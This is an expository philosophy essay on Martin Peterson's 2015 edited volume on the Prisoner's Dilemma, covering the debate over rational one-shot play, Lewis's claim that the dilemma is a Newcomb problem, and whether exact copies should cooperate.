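# Martin Peterson's Introduction to The Prisoner's Dilemma (2015): Rational Play, Newcomb's Problem and Cooperation Between Copies

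## The game in Peterson's introduction and the dispute over rational play

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The game is the best-known example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether a player can have good reason to cooperate when the two play only once. The argument is harder to settle when the players are copies of each other, so that each decides as the other does even though neither choice causes the other.

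In 2015 Cambridge University Press published *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a volume of fourteen new essays on the game. Its editor, the philosopher Martin Peterson of Texas A&M University, wrote the introduction (pages 1–15). The introduction's first section, "An ingenuous example", presents the game through a story about two gangsters. According to the book's index, the formal definitions are on the pages that follow, and the preview of the essays starts on page 9.

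### The game and its terms

In Peterson's *Introduction* (2015), police have arrested two gangsters, Row and Col, for a serious crime. A district attorney who once took a course in game theory gives each an hour to confess or deny the charges. If both confess, each gets ten years in prison. If both deny, each gets two. If only one confesses, the one who confesses gets one year and the other gets twenty. They are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's result and the second is Col's, with years in prison shown as negative numbers.

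| | Col denies | Col confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row denies** | −2, −2 | −20, −1 |
| **Row confesses** | −1, −20 | −10, −10 |

Denying means cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing means defecting. If Col denies, Row serves two years by denying and one by confessing. If Col confesses, Row serves twenty years by denying and ten by confessing. One act *dominates* another if it gives a better result whatever the other player does, so confessing dominates denying for Row, and the same is true for Col. If both prisoners follow this reasoning, they serve ten years each, although they would have served only two each if both had denied.

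Row needs to know only Row's own payoffs for the argument to work, since confessing is better for Row even against an opponent who chooses at random. Standard game theory assumes more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025). It assumes that the players are rational, that each knows the other is rational, that each knows the other knows this, and so on. The argument needs none of these assumptions.

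A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing only their own. Both confessing is the only equilibrium of this game. A prisoner who switched alone to denial would serve twenty years instead of ten, and from any other pair of moves at least one prisoner can shorten their sentence by switching to confession. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Every outcome of this game except the equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. This includes the two in which only one prisoner confesses, because any other outcome would give that prisoner more than one year.

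In a *non-cooperative game*, the players cannot make binding agreements, though they may still choose to cooperate. Even if Row and Col could talk through the wall and promise each other to deny, each would save a year by breaking the promise, and they would have no way to enforce it. In a *symmetric game*, both players have the same moves and payoffs, so swapping their places changes nothing. Symmetry matters for copies because they must face the same problem if they are to solve it in the same way.

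The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the general pattern of the dilemma, which need not involve prisons, as T > R > P > S, where T is the *temptation* of defecting alone, R is the *reward* for mutual cooperation, P is the *punishment* for mutual defection, and S is the *sucker's* payoff for cooperating alone. In Peterson's story these payoffs are −1, −2, −10 and −20. The same entry offers a gentler example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each may keep their cap or hand it over. Each does best by keeping it, whatever the other does, but both would prefer swapping to both keeping.

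The argument from dominance depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Their size matters when players randomize. In some games with the right order, two players who each toss a private coin can both expect more than they would get from mutual cooperation. The Encyclopedia excludes this in symmetric games by requiring R to be at least the average of T and S. Peterson's numbers easily meet this condition, since two years is far better than the average of one and twenty, so no lottery would be better for both Row and Col than mutual denial.

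According to Peterson, the mathematician Albert Tucker coined the name "prisoner's dilemma" in a 1950 lecture on the work of his student John Nash. The Stanford Encyclopedia once gave Tucker the same credit, but now traces the first printed use to Luce and Raiffa in 1957. Tucker did write the prisoners' story, to explain to an audience of Stanford psychologists a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had devised at the RAND Corporation. However, Rasmusen (2005), in a note on the unpublished original, lists the title of Tucker's May 1950 handout as "A Two-Person Dilemma". A version printed in 1983 added "The Prisoner's Dilemma" as a subtitle, which may be where the mistake began. Tucker could still have used the phrase aloud, since the documents show only that he did not use it as the handout's title.

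### The essays by question

Van Basshuysen (2017), in *Book review*, found the order of the volume somewhat haphazard and proposed sorting the essays by theme. The first theme is whether cooperation can be rational in a one-shot game, which has no later rounds in which to reward or punish. Ken Binmore says it cannot, while David Gauthier, Giacomo Bonanno and Peterson himself, in an essay of his own, say for three unrelated reasons that it sometimes can. José Luis Bermúdez takes up a related dispute over David Lewis's claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a form of Newcomb's Problem, in which a player chooses between one box and two after a predictor has acted on a forecast of the choice.

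Other contributors accept that defection is the rational move and look for conditions that change the situation. Jeffrey Barrett studies signals sent before play in evolving populations, Cristina Bicchieri and Alessandro Sontuoso study social norms, and Charles Holt, Cathleen Johnson and David Schmidtz report laboratory experiments with repeated games. Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks ask whether the incentive to defect grows with the number of players. Paul Weirich thinks that a group of rational people who all defect has acted rationally as a group, and that the poor result is excusable because of the game's structure.

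The remaining essays concern how much of the world the game describes. In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) think it describes very little. Douglas MacLean, however, treats climate change as a Prisoner's Dilemma between countries. Luc Bovens thinks the classic stories of overused commons are structured more like a vote in which taking part is a burden. Daniel Hausman asks how anyone could tell which game two people are playing.

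### Binmore: defection follows from the payoffs

The economist Binmore regards the analysis of the one-shot game as trivial. *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore 2015) begins with a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved: suppose everybody behaved like that? Binmore thinks she was wrong, as were Spinoza and Kant, who reasoned in much the same way. "I am not everybody; I am just me", he answers. He argues that if his behaviour doesn't affect what others do, he need not consider what would happen if everyone behaved that way. He suspects that people resist this argument because in many other situations, everybody doing something is an excellent reason to do it too.

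Binmore's positive case depends on what the numbers in the table mean. On the *revealed-preference* view, a payoff records what a person would choose, and one outcome gets a higher number than another because the person would take it when both were on offer. This reverses the natural reading, on which Row confesses because confessing has the higher payoff.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, collects the argument from Binmore's earlier books, where the players are Adam and Eve. The theorist first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If he would defect, the theorist writes a larger payoff for defecting against a cooperator than for cooperating with one. The theorist then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had defected. If he would defect again, defecting gets the larger payoff there too. The table is now a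 Prisoner's Dilemma from Adam's side. But his answers also show that his choice does not depend on what he knows about Eve's, so if he is consistent, he will defect whatever he guesses she will do. Someone who cooperates does not refute the analysis, because that person's payoffs were never those of a Prisoner's Dilemma and the theorist wrote down the wrong game.

Lehtinen agrees that a rational player defects and that a cooperator must have been playing a different game, but he objects to the argument for this conclusion. People in a game never choose between all of its outcomes, so their moves cannot fix its payoffs. Binmore's questions avoid this difficulty only by going outside the game. Adam, asked what he would do if he knew Eve's move, faces a one-person decision that no player of the real game faces. If such outside choices count as evidence about how the game will go, Lehtinen sees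 no reason to count only the two in Binmore's questions. Offered a choice between both cooperating and both defecting, Adam and Eve would each choose mutual cooperation. The case for defection therefore has to rest on dominance as a principle about how to choose, because it does not follow from the definition of a payoff.

This seems right, and it shows where the argument is weakest when the players are copies. Binmore's two questions hold Eve's move fixed while Adam decides. If Eve is a perfect copy of Adam in the same position, her move cannot differ from his, and an Adam who has learned her move is no longer in the position she was in when she made it. His answers are still good evidence of which outcomes he prefers, but they are less obviously evidence of what he should do when he does not know her move and believes that it will match his own. Binmore relies on the word "consistent" to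 get from the two informed choices to the uninformed one. A defender can reply that the match makes no difference because Adam's choice does not *cause* Eve's, but that is a thesis about rational choice, and it needs an argument beyond a statement of the payoffs.

### Gauthier: Pareto efficiency as the aim

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the moral philosopher Gauthier (2015) agrees with Binmore that, given the payoffs in the table, defecting gives each player more expected utility (the average of the payoffs, weighted by how probable they are) whatever the other does. Unlike Binmore, he denies that this makes defecting rational. By the maximizer's own measure, two players who both reject that inference do better than two who accept it.

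In van Basshuysen's summary, Gauthier uses the label *best-reply theories* for his opponents' view that rational players each choose the best reply to the other's choice and so reach an equilibrium. Binmore's version counts all and only equilibrium strategies as rational. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter version in 1988, which selects exactly one equilibrium for every game. Gauthier holds that being part of an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strategy to be rational. In his view, rational players seek a Pareto-efficient outcome when the other player is likely to cooperate too. Otherwise they give the best reply, which is to defect. He therefore does not recommend that Row deny the charges and risk twenty years in prison when the other prisoner is likely to confess.

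The orthodox answer is that if Col is likely to deny, Row saves a year by confessing, and the more likely Col is to deny, the surer Row can be of getting only one year. Gauthier has to say that saving this year is not a reason, or not a sufficient one, for a rational person in Row's place to confess. The two men thus disagree about what a theory of rationality should judge. Binmore judges a single act, taking the other person's act as given, while Gauthier judges how two people deal with each other and finds it absurd that a theory of practical reason should direct both of them to the one cell in the table that is worse for both than another.

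Gauthier's condition alone doesn't settle whether Row should deny or confess when playing against a perfect copy. The copy is likely to deny exactly when Row is. If both deny, Row has cooperated with a cooperator, and if both confess, Row has defected against a defector. Both are consistent with Gauthier's advice, so the choice between them has to rest on the preference for the efficient outcome.

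That preference needs a precise rule, because efficiency alone does not single out one outcome. Three of Peterson's four outcomes are efficient, and in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, every outcome is. Citing page 41 of the volume, van Basshuysen gives Gauthier's rule in two parts. If some equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, players should choose a Pareto-efficient equilibrium. If none is, they should choose an outcome that is better for them than every equilibrium. The rule gives the intended result for Row and Col. Their only equilibrium is inefficient, so the second part applies and both deny.

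Van Basshuysen then tries the rule on Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | II swerves | II goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **I swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **I goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Neither move dominates, since going straight is better against a driver who swerves and swerving is better against one who does not. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a mixed equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 9/10. Against an opponent who plays this mixture, swerving has an expected payoff of 9/10 × 0 + 1/10 × (−1) = −1/10, and going straight has an expected payoff of 9/10 × 1 + 1/10 × (−10) = −1/10, so neither driver can gain by changing the mixture.

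Both drivers would do better than this by swerving for certain and getting 0, so the mixed equilibrium is inefficient and Gauthier's rule discards it. The rule keeps the two lopsided equilibria because they are efficient, and the players never reach its second part. The rule therefore leads two would-be cooperators to an outcome in which one wins and the other loses. It rules out the compromise in which both swerve, although that outcome is also efficient and is the one two equally strong bargainers would choose if they could make a binding agreement. Van Basshuysen also objects that Gauthier requires his theory to name one efficient equilibrium as the rational outcome. Since the drivers' positions are identical, no reason could favour one of the two remaining equilibria over the other. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects a single equilibrium in this game, but it selects the inefficient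 mixed one.

This objection to the rule succeeds. Gauthier could give up the demand for a single answer, but that would meet only the second complaint, not the first. He could also confine the rule to games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but he offers it as part of a general theory of practical rationality, and a principle designed for one game would persuade only people who already wanted to cooperate in it. Van Basshuysen acknowledges that some other consistent theory might still recommend cooperation.

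The trouble with Chicken is even clearer when the drivers are copies. Two drivers who reason identically cannot choose opposite moves, so they cannot choose the outcomes that the rule recommends. They can only adopt the same probability *q* of going straight and randomize independently. The gains and losses from the lopsided outcomes then cancel, and each driver expects −10*q*², which is highest when *q* is zero. Copies who ask which shared policy would serve them best will therefore both swerve, and in Peterson's game the same question leads both to deny. Binmore and Gauthier disagree about whether a rational player is entitled to ask that question when the player's choice does not affect the other's.

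### Hausman: years in prison may not be the payoffs

The discussion so far assumes that the numbers in the table are the players' real payoffs. Peterson stipulates that the numbers represent each prisoner's evaluation of the outcomes, and that both want as little time in prison as possible. In a real case, someone would have to find out how the players evaluate the outcomes.

Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, holds that a payoff shows only where an outcome falls in a player's ranking. In his table, each player's best outcome is numbered 4 and the worst 1, but replacing one 4 with 12, the other with 12,468 and both 1s with −36 would leave the game unchanged. The rankings are *total* evaluations, which take in everything that matters to the player, including sympathy and fairness as well as money or freedom. Like Lehtinen, he denies that behaviour can define these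 rankings. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but no move in the game could reveal this preference because the other player decides whether to cooperate.

The practical difficulty van Basshuysen reports arises in experiments, where researchers pay their subjects in money and write the sums into the table. If the subjects also care about treating a partner decently, someone who gives up money to cooperate may appear to choose a dominated act when that act is in fact the best by their own ranking. With Peterson's numbers, even a small concern for the other player changes the game. If Row minds each year Col serves one-tenth as much as a year of Row's own, Row's total is −2.2 when both deny. If Row confesses while Col denies, it is −1 for Row's own year and −2 for Col's twenty, or −3, so denying is now the better reply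 to denial. Against a confession, Row still prefers to confess, at −11 against −20.1. If Col feels the same way, neither act dominates, and both denying is an equilibrium alongside both confessing. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Each player now wants to cooperate if the other will, so the remaining problem is one of trust.

Hausman warns that people who seem to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma may have been playing a different game, which weakens any inference from their behavior to the claim that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma is rational. Binmore agrees, although he and Hausman disagree about what a preference is. The problem of copies remains, however. If a prisoner cares only about his own sentence, his copy also cares only about his own, and thinking alike doesn't make either care whether the other serves twenty years. Their payoffs are still those in Peterson's table, so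 confessing still dominates.

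## Lewis's argument that the Prisoner's Dilemma is Newcomb's Problem

A prisoner who plays against a copy of himself cannot affect what the copy chooses, but his own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. Philosophers have mainly used another puzzle, Newcomb's Problem, to debate whether such evidence should count in a decision. In 1979 David Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem are the same problem.

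### Newcomb's Problem and its two answers

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's Problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined the chooser and predicted the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The chooser knows all this, believes that the predictor is reliable, and cares only about the money.

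| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Chooser takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box contains $1 million or nothing, so it dominates taking only the opaque box. But people who take only the opaque box usually find the million in it, while people who take both usually find it empty.

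*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, and *causal decision theory* recommends the act that would do most to improve it. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, gives a formula for each. Let the states S be the possible situations that the chooser cannot influence, such as the box being full or empty, and let V be the value of performing act A in a given state. The two theories then score A as follows:

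- Evidential: the sum over all states of Pr(S given A) × V(S and A)
- Causal: the sum over all states of Pr(S) × V(S and A)

The only difference is that the evidential theory uses the probability of each state given the act, while the causal theory uses the probability of the state by itself.

Gallow's predictor is right only 60% of the time, but the evidential and causal theories still recommend different choices. On the evidential theory, taking one box is worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000, and taking both is worth 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000. On the causal theory, there is some probability *p* that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is and however accurate the predictor is.

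### From the predictor to the other prisoner

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, begins by changing the prisoners' payoffs from years to dollars. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it. Leaving it earns a prisoner nothing, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. Taking the money is defecting, which Lewis calls "ratting", and leaving it is cooperating. With Row and Col as the prisoners, the table is:

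| | Col leaves the $1,000 | Col takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row leaves the $1,000** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **Row takes the $1,000** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Row's payoffs are the same as those of the chooser in Newcomb's Problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that any two positive sums would work, as long as the sum a player can give is larger than the sum a player can keep.

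Lewis describes Row's decision by three conditions:

1. Row may take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. Row may also get a million, but nothing Row does now has any effect on whether it comes.
3. Row gets the million if and only if Col leaves Col's thousand.

Newcomb's chooser also meets conditions 1 and 2, so the only apparent difference lies in condition 3. Lewis removes it by starting from Newcomb's version of that condition and rewriting it until he reaches the prisoners' version. Row gets the million if and only if:

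- a predictor forecasts that Row will leave the thousand;
- a potentially predictive process has an outcome that could support that forecast;
- a replica of Row leaves his thousand;
- Col leaves the thousand.

Lewis gets from the forecast to the process by dropping details he thinks are inessential. The forecast does not have to come before the choice, because filling the box early is only one way to ensure that the choice cannot affect its contents. Nobody even has to make a forecast. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that puts money in the box, and the chooser would face the same problem.

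Lewis's main example of a predictive process is simulation. To find out whether Row will take the thousand, someone could make a replica of Row, place it in a replica of Row's situation and see what it does. The replica might be a duplicate made atom by atom or a pattern of bits in a computer. Some replicas match the original more reliably than others, but even a poor one may have some predictive power. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, and Col is such a person.

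Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner's choice replaces the prediction. The argument does not show that every Newcomb problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a predictor need not face a dilemma. It depends most on the last rewriting, because an ordinary fellow prisoner may be a very poor replica.

### How much alike the prisoners must be

Lewis answers this worry by calculating how reliable a replica has to be for the two theories to disagree. Let *a* be Row's probability that Col leaves the thousand, given that Row leaves it. Let *b* be Row's probability that Col takes the thousand, given that Row takes it. Lewis calls the average of *a* and *b* the *average estimated reliability*. If the million has value M and the thousand has value *r*M, the evidential theory gives these expected values:

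- Leaving the thousand: *a*M
- Taking the thousand: (1 − *b*)M + *r*M

On the evidential theory, leaving the thousand is better when the average estimated reliability, (*a* + *b*)/2, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. The causal theory recommends taking the thousand at any level of reliability, so the two theories disagree whenever the average is above this threshold.

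If Row thinks that the two choices are unrelated, *a* and *b* add up to 1 whatever Row expects of Col, and their average is exactly one half, so even a faint connection is enough. Neal (2026) reaches the same threshold in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* by asking how far a player's own move shifts the probability that the other cooperates. The evidential theory recommends cooperating if cooperating raises that probability by more than 0.0005 and defecting lowers it by as much.

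Neal also points out that *a* and *b* can differ greatly for a given average. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the evidential theory favours leaving the thousand, because the expected payoff is $200,000, against $101,000 for taking it. Yet someone who leaves it has an 80% chance of getting nothing. Neal suspects that some supposed followers of the evidential theory would take both boxes in this case.

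The threshold is so low because a million is so much more than a thousand. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example in which the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque box can hold only $1,100. The predictor must then be right more than 95.45% of the time. If a prisoner in Peterson's story thinks the other is equally likely to match either move, denying the charges is the better choice under the evidential theory only if he puts the probability of a match above 19/27, or about 70%.

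Lewis thinks a prisoner should defect however alike the two prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. Row's choice doesn't affect whether Col takes his thousand dollars, so Row is a thousand dollars better off if he takes his own. Lewis would take both of Newcomb's boxes for the same reason.

Lewis's identification of the two puzzles implies only that they should get the same answer, so it does not by itself support this verdict. A reader who finds it obvious that twins should cooperate could use the identification to argue for taking one box. It does give Lewis a reply to people who dismiss Newcomb's Problem as too strange to teach anything about rational choice, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are common and, if he is right, Newcomb problems are too.

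### Players who expect to match for separate reasons

J. Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. His counterexamples, as Badici presents them, are games in which a player is nearly certain that both players will make the same move, but has independent grounds for her beliefs about her own move and the other player's.

Suppose Row is 99% sure that he will take the thousand and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that Col will. The probability that they match is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. But if Row left the money, that would be no evidence that Col will leave it, and the probability that Col does would still be 1%. So *a* is 0.01, *b* is 0.99, and their average is 0.5. Both theories tell Row to take the thousand. Sobel accepts that psychological twins do face a Newcomb problem, because they think so similarly that each one's choice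 is strong evidence of the other's.

Badici accepts the counterexample but denies that it applies to Lewis's argument. Col is a good replica because he reasons as Row does, and two people can be almost sure to act alike without reasoning alike. Lewis had also allowed for cases below his threshold. He says in a note that such a case "might legitimately be called a version of Newcomb's Problem" because it still meets the conditions, even though every theory recommends defecting.

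This saves the identification but makes it less useful to Lewis. If a game can be a Newcomb problem even when the two theories recommend the same choice, the fact that Prisoner's Dilemmas are common does not show that the theories often conflict. To show that, Lewis also needs real players to treat their own choices as evidence about each other's. Badici grants that anyone who makes the conflict part of the definition of Newcomb's Problem has reason to reject the identification or at least qualify it.

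### Bermúdez on the missing outcomes

José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that no Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. His 2013 article, which Badici analyses in detail, argues from what the players know. Newcomb's chooser is confident that the million depends on the prediction. Bermúdez argues that for Row to be in the same position, Row must be confident that Col's move corresponds to a prediction of Row's move, and so that Col is a reliable replica. But then Row can no longer take seriously the two outcomes in which only one of them takes the thousand. According to Bermúdez, someone who thinks two of the four outcomes are practically impossible cannot believe he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bermúdez finds the same mistake in the symmetry argument, which holds that players who reason alike must choose alike and so should cooperate.

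Badici replies that Lewis's argument does not need this confidence. Row has to know that the million depends on Col's choice, which he knows from the rules of the game, but he does not have to think that Col's choice is an accurate guide to his own. If he thinks it matches his own 60% of the time, the two theories already disagree, and he still gives a 40% chance to the outcomes that Bermúdez says he must ignore. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, had already concluded that Bermúdez's argument is unsound and that Lewis is right. The title is Lewis's phrase, from the passage where he says that replicas can be better or worse.

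The reply defends Lewis's premise that a poor replica is enough. It succeeds for ordinary prisoners but does not help with perfect copies, who are sure to make the same choice. Mark Thomas Walker's objection is more useful for that case. According to the abstract of his 2015 rejoinder on PhilArchive, he argued that Bermúdez's criticism presupposes that the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's Problem.

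That assumption needs a defence, because a perfect predictor rules out the same two outcomes in Newcomb's Problem. Nobody who faces one leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing. If the missing outcomes mean that copies are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they should also mean that someone facing a perfect predictor is not in a Newcomb problem, so they give no reason to treat the two puzzles differently.

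The loss probably does not have this effect in either case. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because of its payoffs, which are the same whether Col is a stranger or a duplicate. Row's certainty that their choices will match may be a reason to ignore the dominance argument, but that is a claim about how to play the game.

### Whether the predictor is a player

Bermúdez took up Walker's challenge in 2015, in his essay for Peterson's volume and in a separate reply. His new argument distinguishes two kinds of choice. In a *parametric* choice, one person acts against a fixed environment. In a *strategic* choice, several people act, and what is rational for each depends partly on what the others do. Bermúdez holds that the Prisoner's Dilemma is strategic and Newcomb's Problem parametric, so they cannot be the same. He argues that the predictor is not a player because the predictor in effect knows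 what the chooser will do, makes no real choice (the chooser's act determines the prediction), and does not act on preferences about the outcomes.

Badici disputes all three. Even a very reliable predictor may not know what the chooser will do, and Lewis's version needs only a predictor slightly better than chance. Condition 2 also rules out the chooser's act causally determining the prediction. Without that condition, taking both boxes could cost the chooser the million, and there would be no argument for taking both.

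Badici's answer about preferences is weaker. He says that a predictor prefers to be right, but Lewis allows a machine to fill the box, and a machine need not prefer anything. Even a predictor who wanted to be right would not be in Col's position, since Col wants money and has a dominant move. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, had similarly argued that both prisoners can gain from cooperating, but that it is unclear what would count as a gain for the predictor.

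Lewis can accept this, because his argument does not require the predictor to be a player. He compares each prisoner's decision with that of Newcomb's chooser. In both, something outside the person's control determines whether they get the million. Col's preferences matter to Row as evidence of what Col will do. Once Row has formed his probabilities from them, each theory applies to those probabilities just as it does in Newcomb's Problem. Walker also held that the distinction between parametric and strategic choice is no reason to reject Lewis's view. Neal calls the objection a dispute about terminology that leaves open what the players should do and whether the theories disagree about it.

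### Real prisoners and exact copies

Lewis's claim that Newcomb's Problem is common in everyday life is easier to challenge than his claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma is Newcomb's Problem. Woodward argues that the common Prisoner's Dilemmas are repeated games, such as trade between countries, while Lewis's argument concerns a game played once. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) accepts that the two problems are the same and extends this to repeated games, concluding that one should take both boxes if the problem occurs once and only one if it recurs indefinitely.

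Bermúdez raised a further doubt in a 2018 essay that Gallow reviews. He counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if the two theories imply different choices, and he thinks realistic cases fail this test because a person can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before choosing. Conditioning on the choice then doesn't change the probabilities, so the two theories imply the same choice. Applied to the prisoners, this would mean that Row already knows from his own inclinations anything he could learn about Col from his choice.

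Neal quotes Arif Ahmed's reply to an argument of this kind. Ahmed says that two players may share a way of deliberating without either knowing in advance what the result will be. Knowing their initial inclinations would not be enough to tell them, because they would learn the result only by deciding.

Neal shows how little the players need to have in common. He describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, with the payoffs in Lewis's table. Alice thinks she is typical of people in her position, but does not know what fraction of them cooperate. Suppose she knows as much as if she had seen 100 such people, half of whom cooperated. Her own cooperation would count as one more case and raise her probability that Sue cooperates from 50% to 51/101, or about 50.5%. This is roughly ten times the shift needed for the evidential theory to recommend cooperation. The theory would keep recommending it until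 her knowledge was equivalent to about 1,000 cases. If she knew the exact fraction, and knew that each person chose independently, her choice would give her no evidence about Sue's.

Two strangers can therefore face the conflict Lewis described, provided they are uncertain how people like them behave. Neal still sees a difference from Newcomb's Problem, because nobody predicts what Alice *in particular* will do, and Sue's choice is just as good a guide to any other embezzler of the same type. He thinks a better comparison is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the contents of the box depend on what most people in a population choose. He concludes that Alice should defect. The difference he describes matters less as the players become more alike. If Sue were a replica of Alice, Sue's choice would be evidence about Alice in a way that it would not be about other embezzlers.

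With exact replicas, however, the two puzzles can differ in another way. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. Suppose the two are equally likely. Leaving the transparent box costs the chooser $1,000 if they are the real person, but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box if they are the simulation. The expected gain is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

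This reasoning does not apply to Lewis's prisoners. It assumes that the simulated chooser cares about the real person's winnings, but each prisoner wants money only for himself and can cause only the other prisoner to receive the million. Neal's case also violates Lewis's condition 2, because the chooser's act may cause the box to be filled. A causal decision theorist could therefore take one box from a predictor who runs simulations and still defect against an exact copy.

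## Whether copies should cooperate

Suppose Row and Col are copies of each other and both know it. On Lewis's view, each should still confess. Many people find this hard to accept, because the copies would serve ten years each if both confessed but only two if both denied. The *symmetry argument* is meant to prove that they should deny.

### The symmetry argument

The argument has six steps:

1. Row and Col are in the same situation, with the same moves, payoffs and information.
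2. They reason in the same way.
3. So they will make the same choice.
4. So only two outcomes are possible: both deny or both confess.
5. Each prefers two years in prison to ten.
6. So each should deny.

Perfectly rational players might reason alike because every rational person reasons correctly. Copies reason alike because they are built alike, whether or not they are rational. In the extreme case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the other prisoner is wired the same way as Row, so the two necessarily do the same thing.

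The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version of the argument in 1977 and again in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he wanted to show that under certain conditions reason requires cooperation in the one-shot game.

The best-known defence of cooperation is by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose one move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to play against all nineteen others for real money (Hofstadter 1985, *Metamagical Themas*). Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. A defector who met a cooperator would get $5, and the cooperator would get nothing. Each friend would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

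Hofstadter reasoned that if the problem has a correct answer, everyone who thinks it through will find it, just as two schoolchildren working separately will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So either all rational players cooperate or all defect, and they cooperate because each then gets $57 instead of $19. He called players *superrational* if they are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on it, and so on.

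Hofstadter denied that this involves any mysterious influence between minds. The other players' answers could already be in sealed envelopes on your desk. When a pupil corrects her own answer from 49 to 39, she changes her mind about what the numbers in the other envelopes were all along, without imagining that they have changed. He thought a player who reasons her way from defecting to cooperating should revise her beliefs about the envelopes in the same way.

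Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the six had not used his argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. The result shows that these twenty clever people reasoned differently from the same letter, whereas copies would reason alike. It doesn't show which choice was rational.

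### What matching leaves open

In his review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, Binmore calls the symmetry argument the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. Critics like Binmore can accept that rational players will choose alike, but two players who both confess also choose alike, so this does not show which choice is rational. If the dominance argument is sound, rational Row and Col both confess for the same reason, and the first three steps of the symmetry argument are all true.

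In that case the fourth step is misleading. If rational players can reach only one answer and that answer is to confess, they cannot both deny. Hofstadter compares the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who he insists do not choose the answer. A pupil who would win a prize if everybody wrote 49 would still be wrong to write it. Yet Hofstadter's player picks the common answer by asking which one would be better for her.

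Hofstadter could reply that a choice between C and D, unlike a division problem, is about money, so comparing $57 with $19 is part of working out the answer. But a defender of dominance also compares amounts of money. The two sides disagree about which amounts to compare, and the fact that rational players make the same choice does not settle that disagreement.

The reply is weaker when the players are copies. Copies choose alike because of how they are made, so if Row makes a mistake, Col makes it too. Both might therefore deny even if denying is irrational. Until Row decides, they could still both deny or both confess, and Row knows that Col will choose as he does. To reject the symmetry argument here, a critic has to appeal to causation.

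Collins (2022) makes that appeal in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*. His prisoner, Andrea, decides to stay silent because she expects her partner Bryan to do the same. She should then notice that confessing instead would save her a year, since her switch wouldn't make Bryan switch. Collins concludes that her decision to stay silent is unstable and so not rational.

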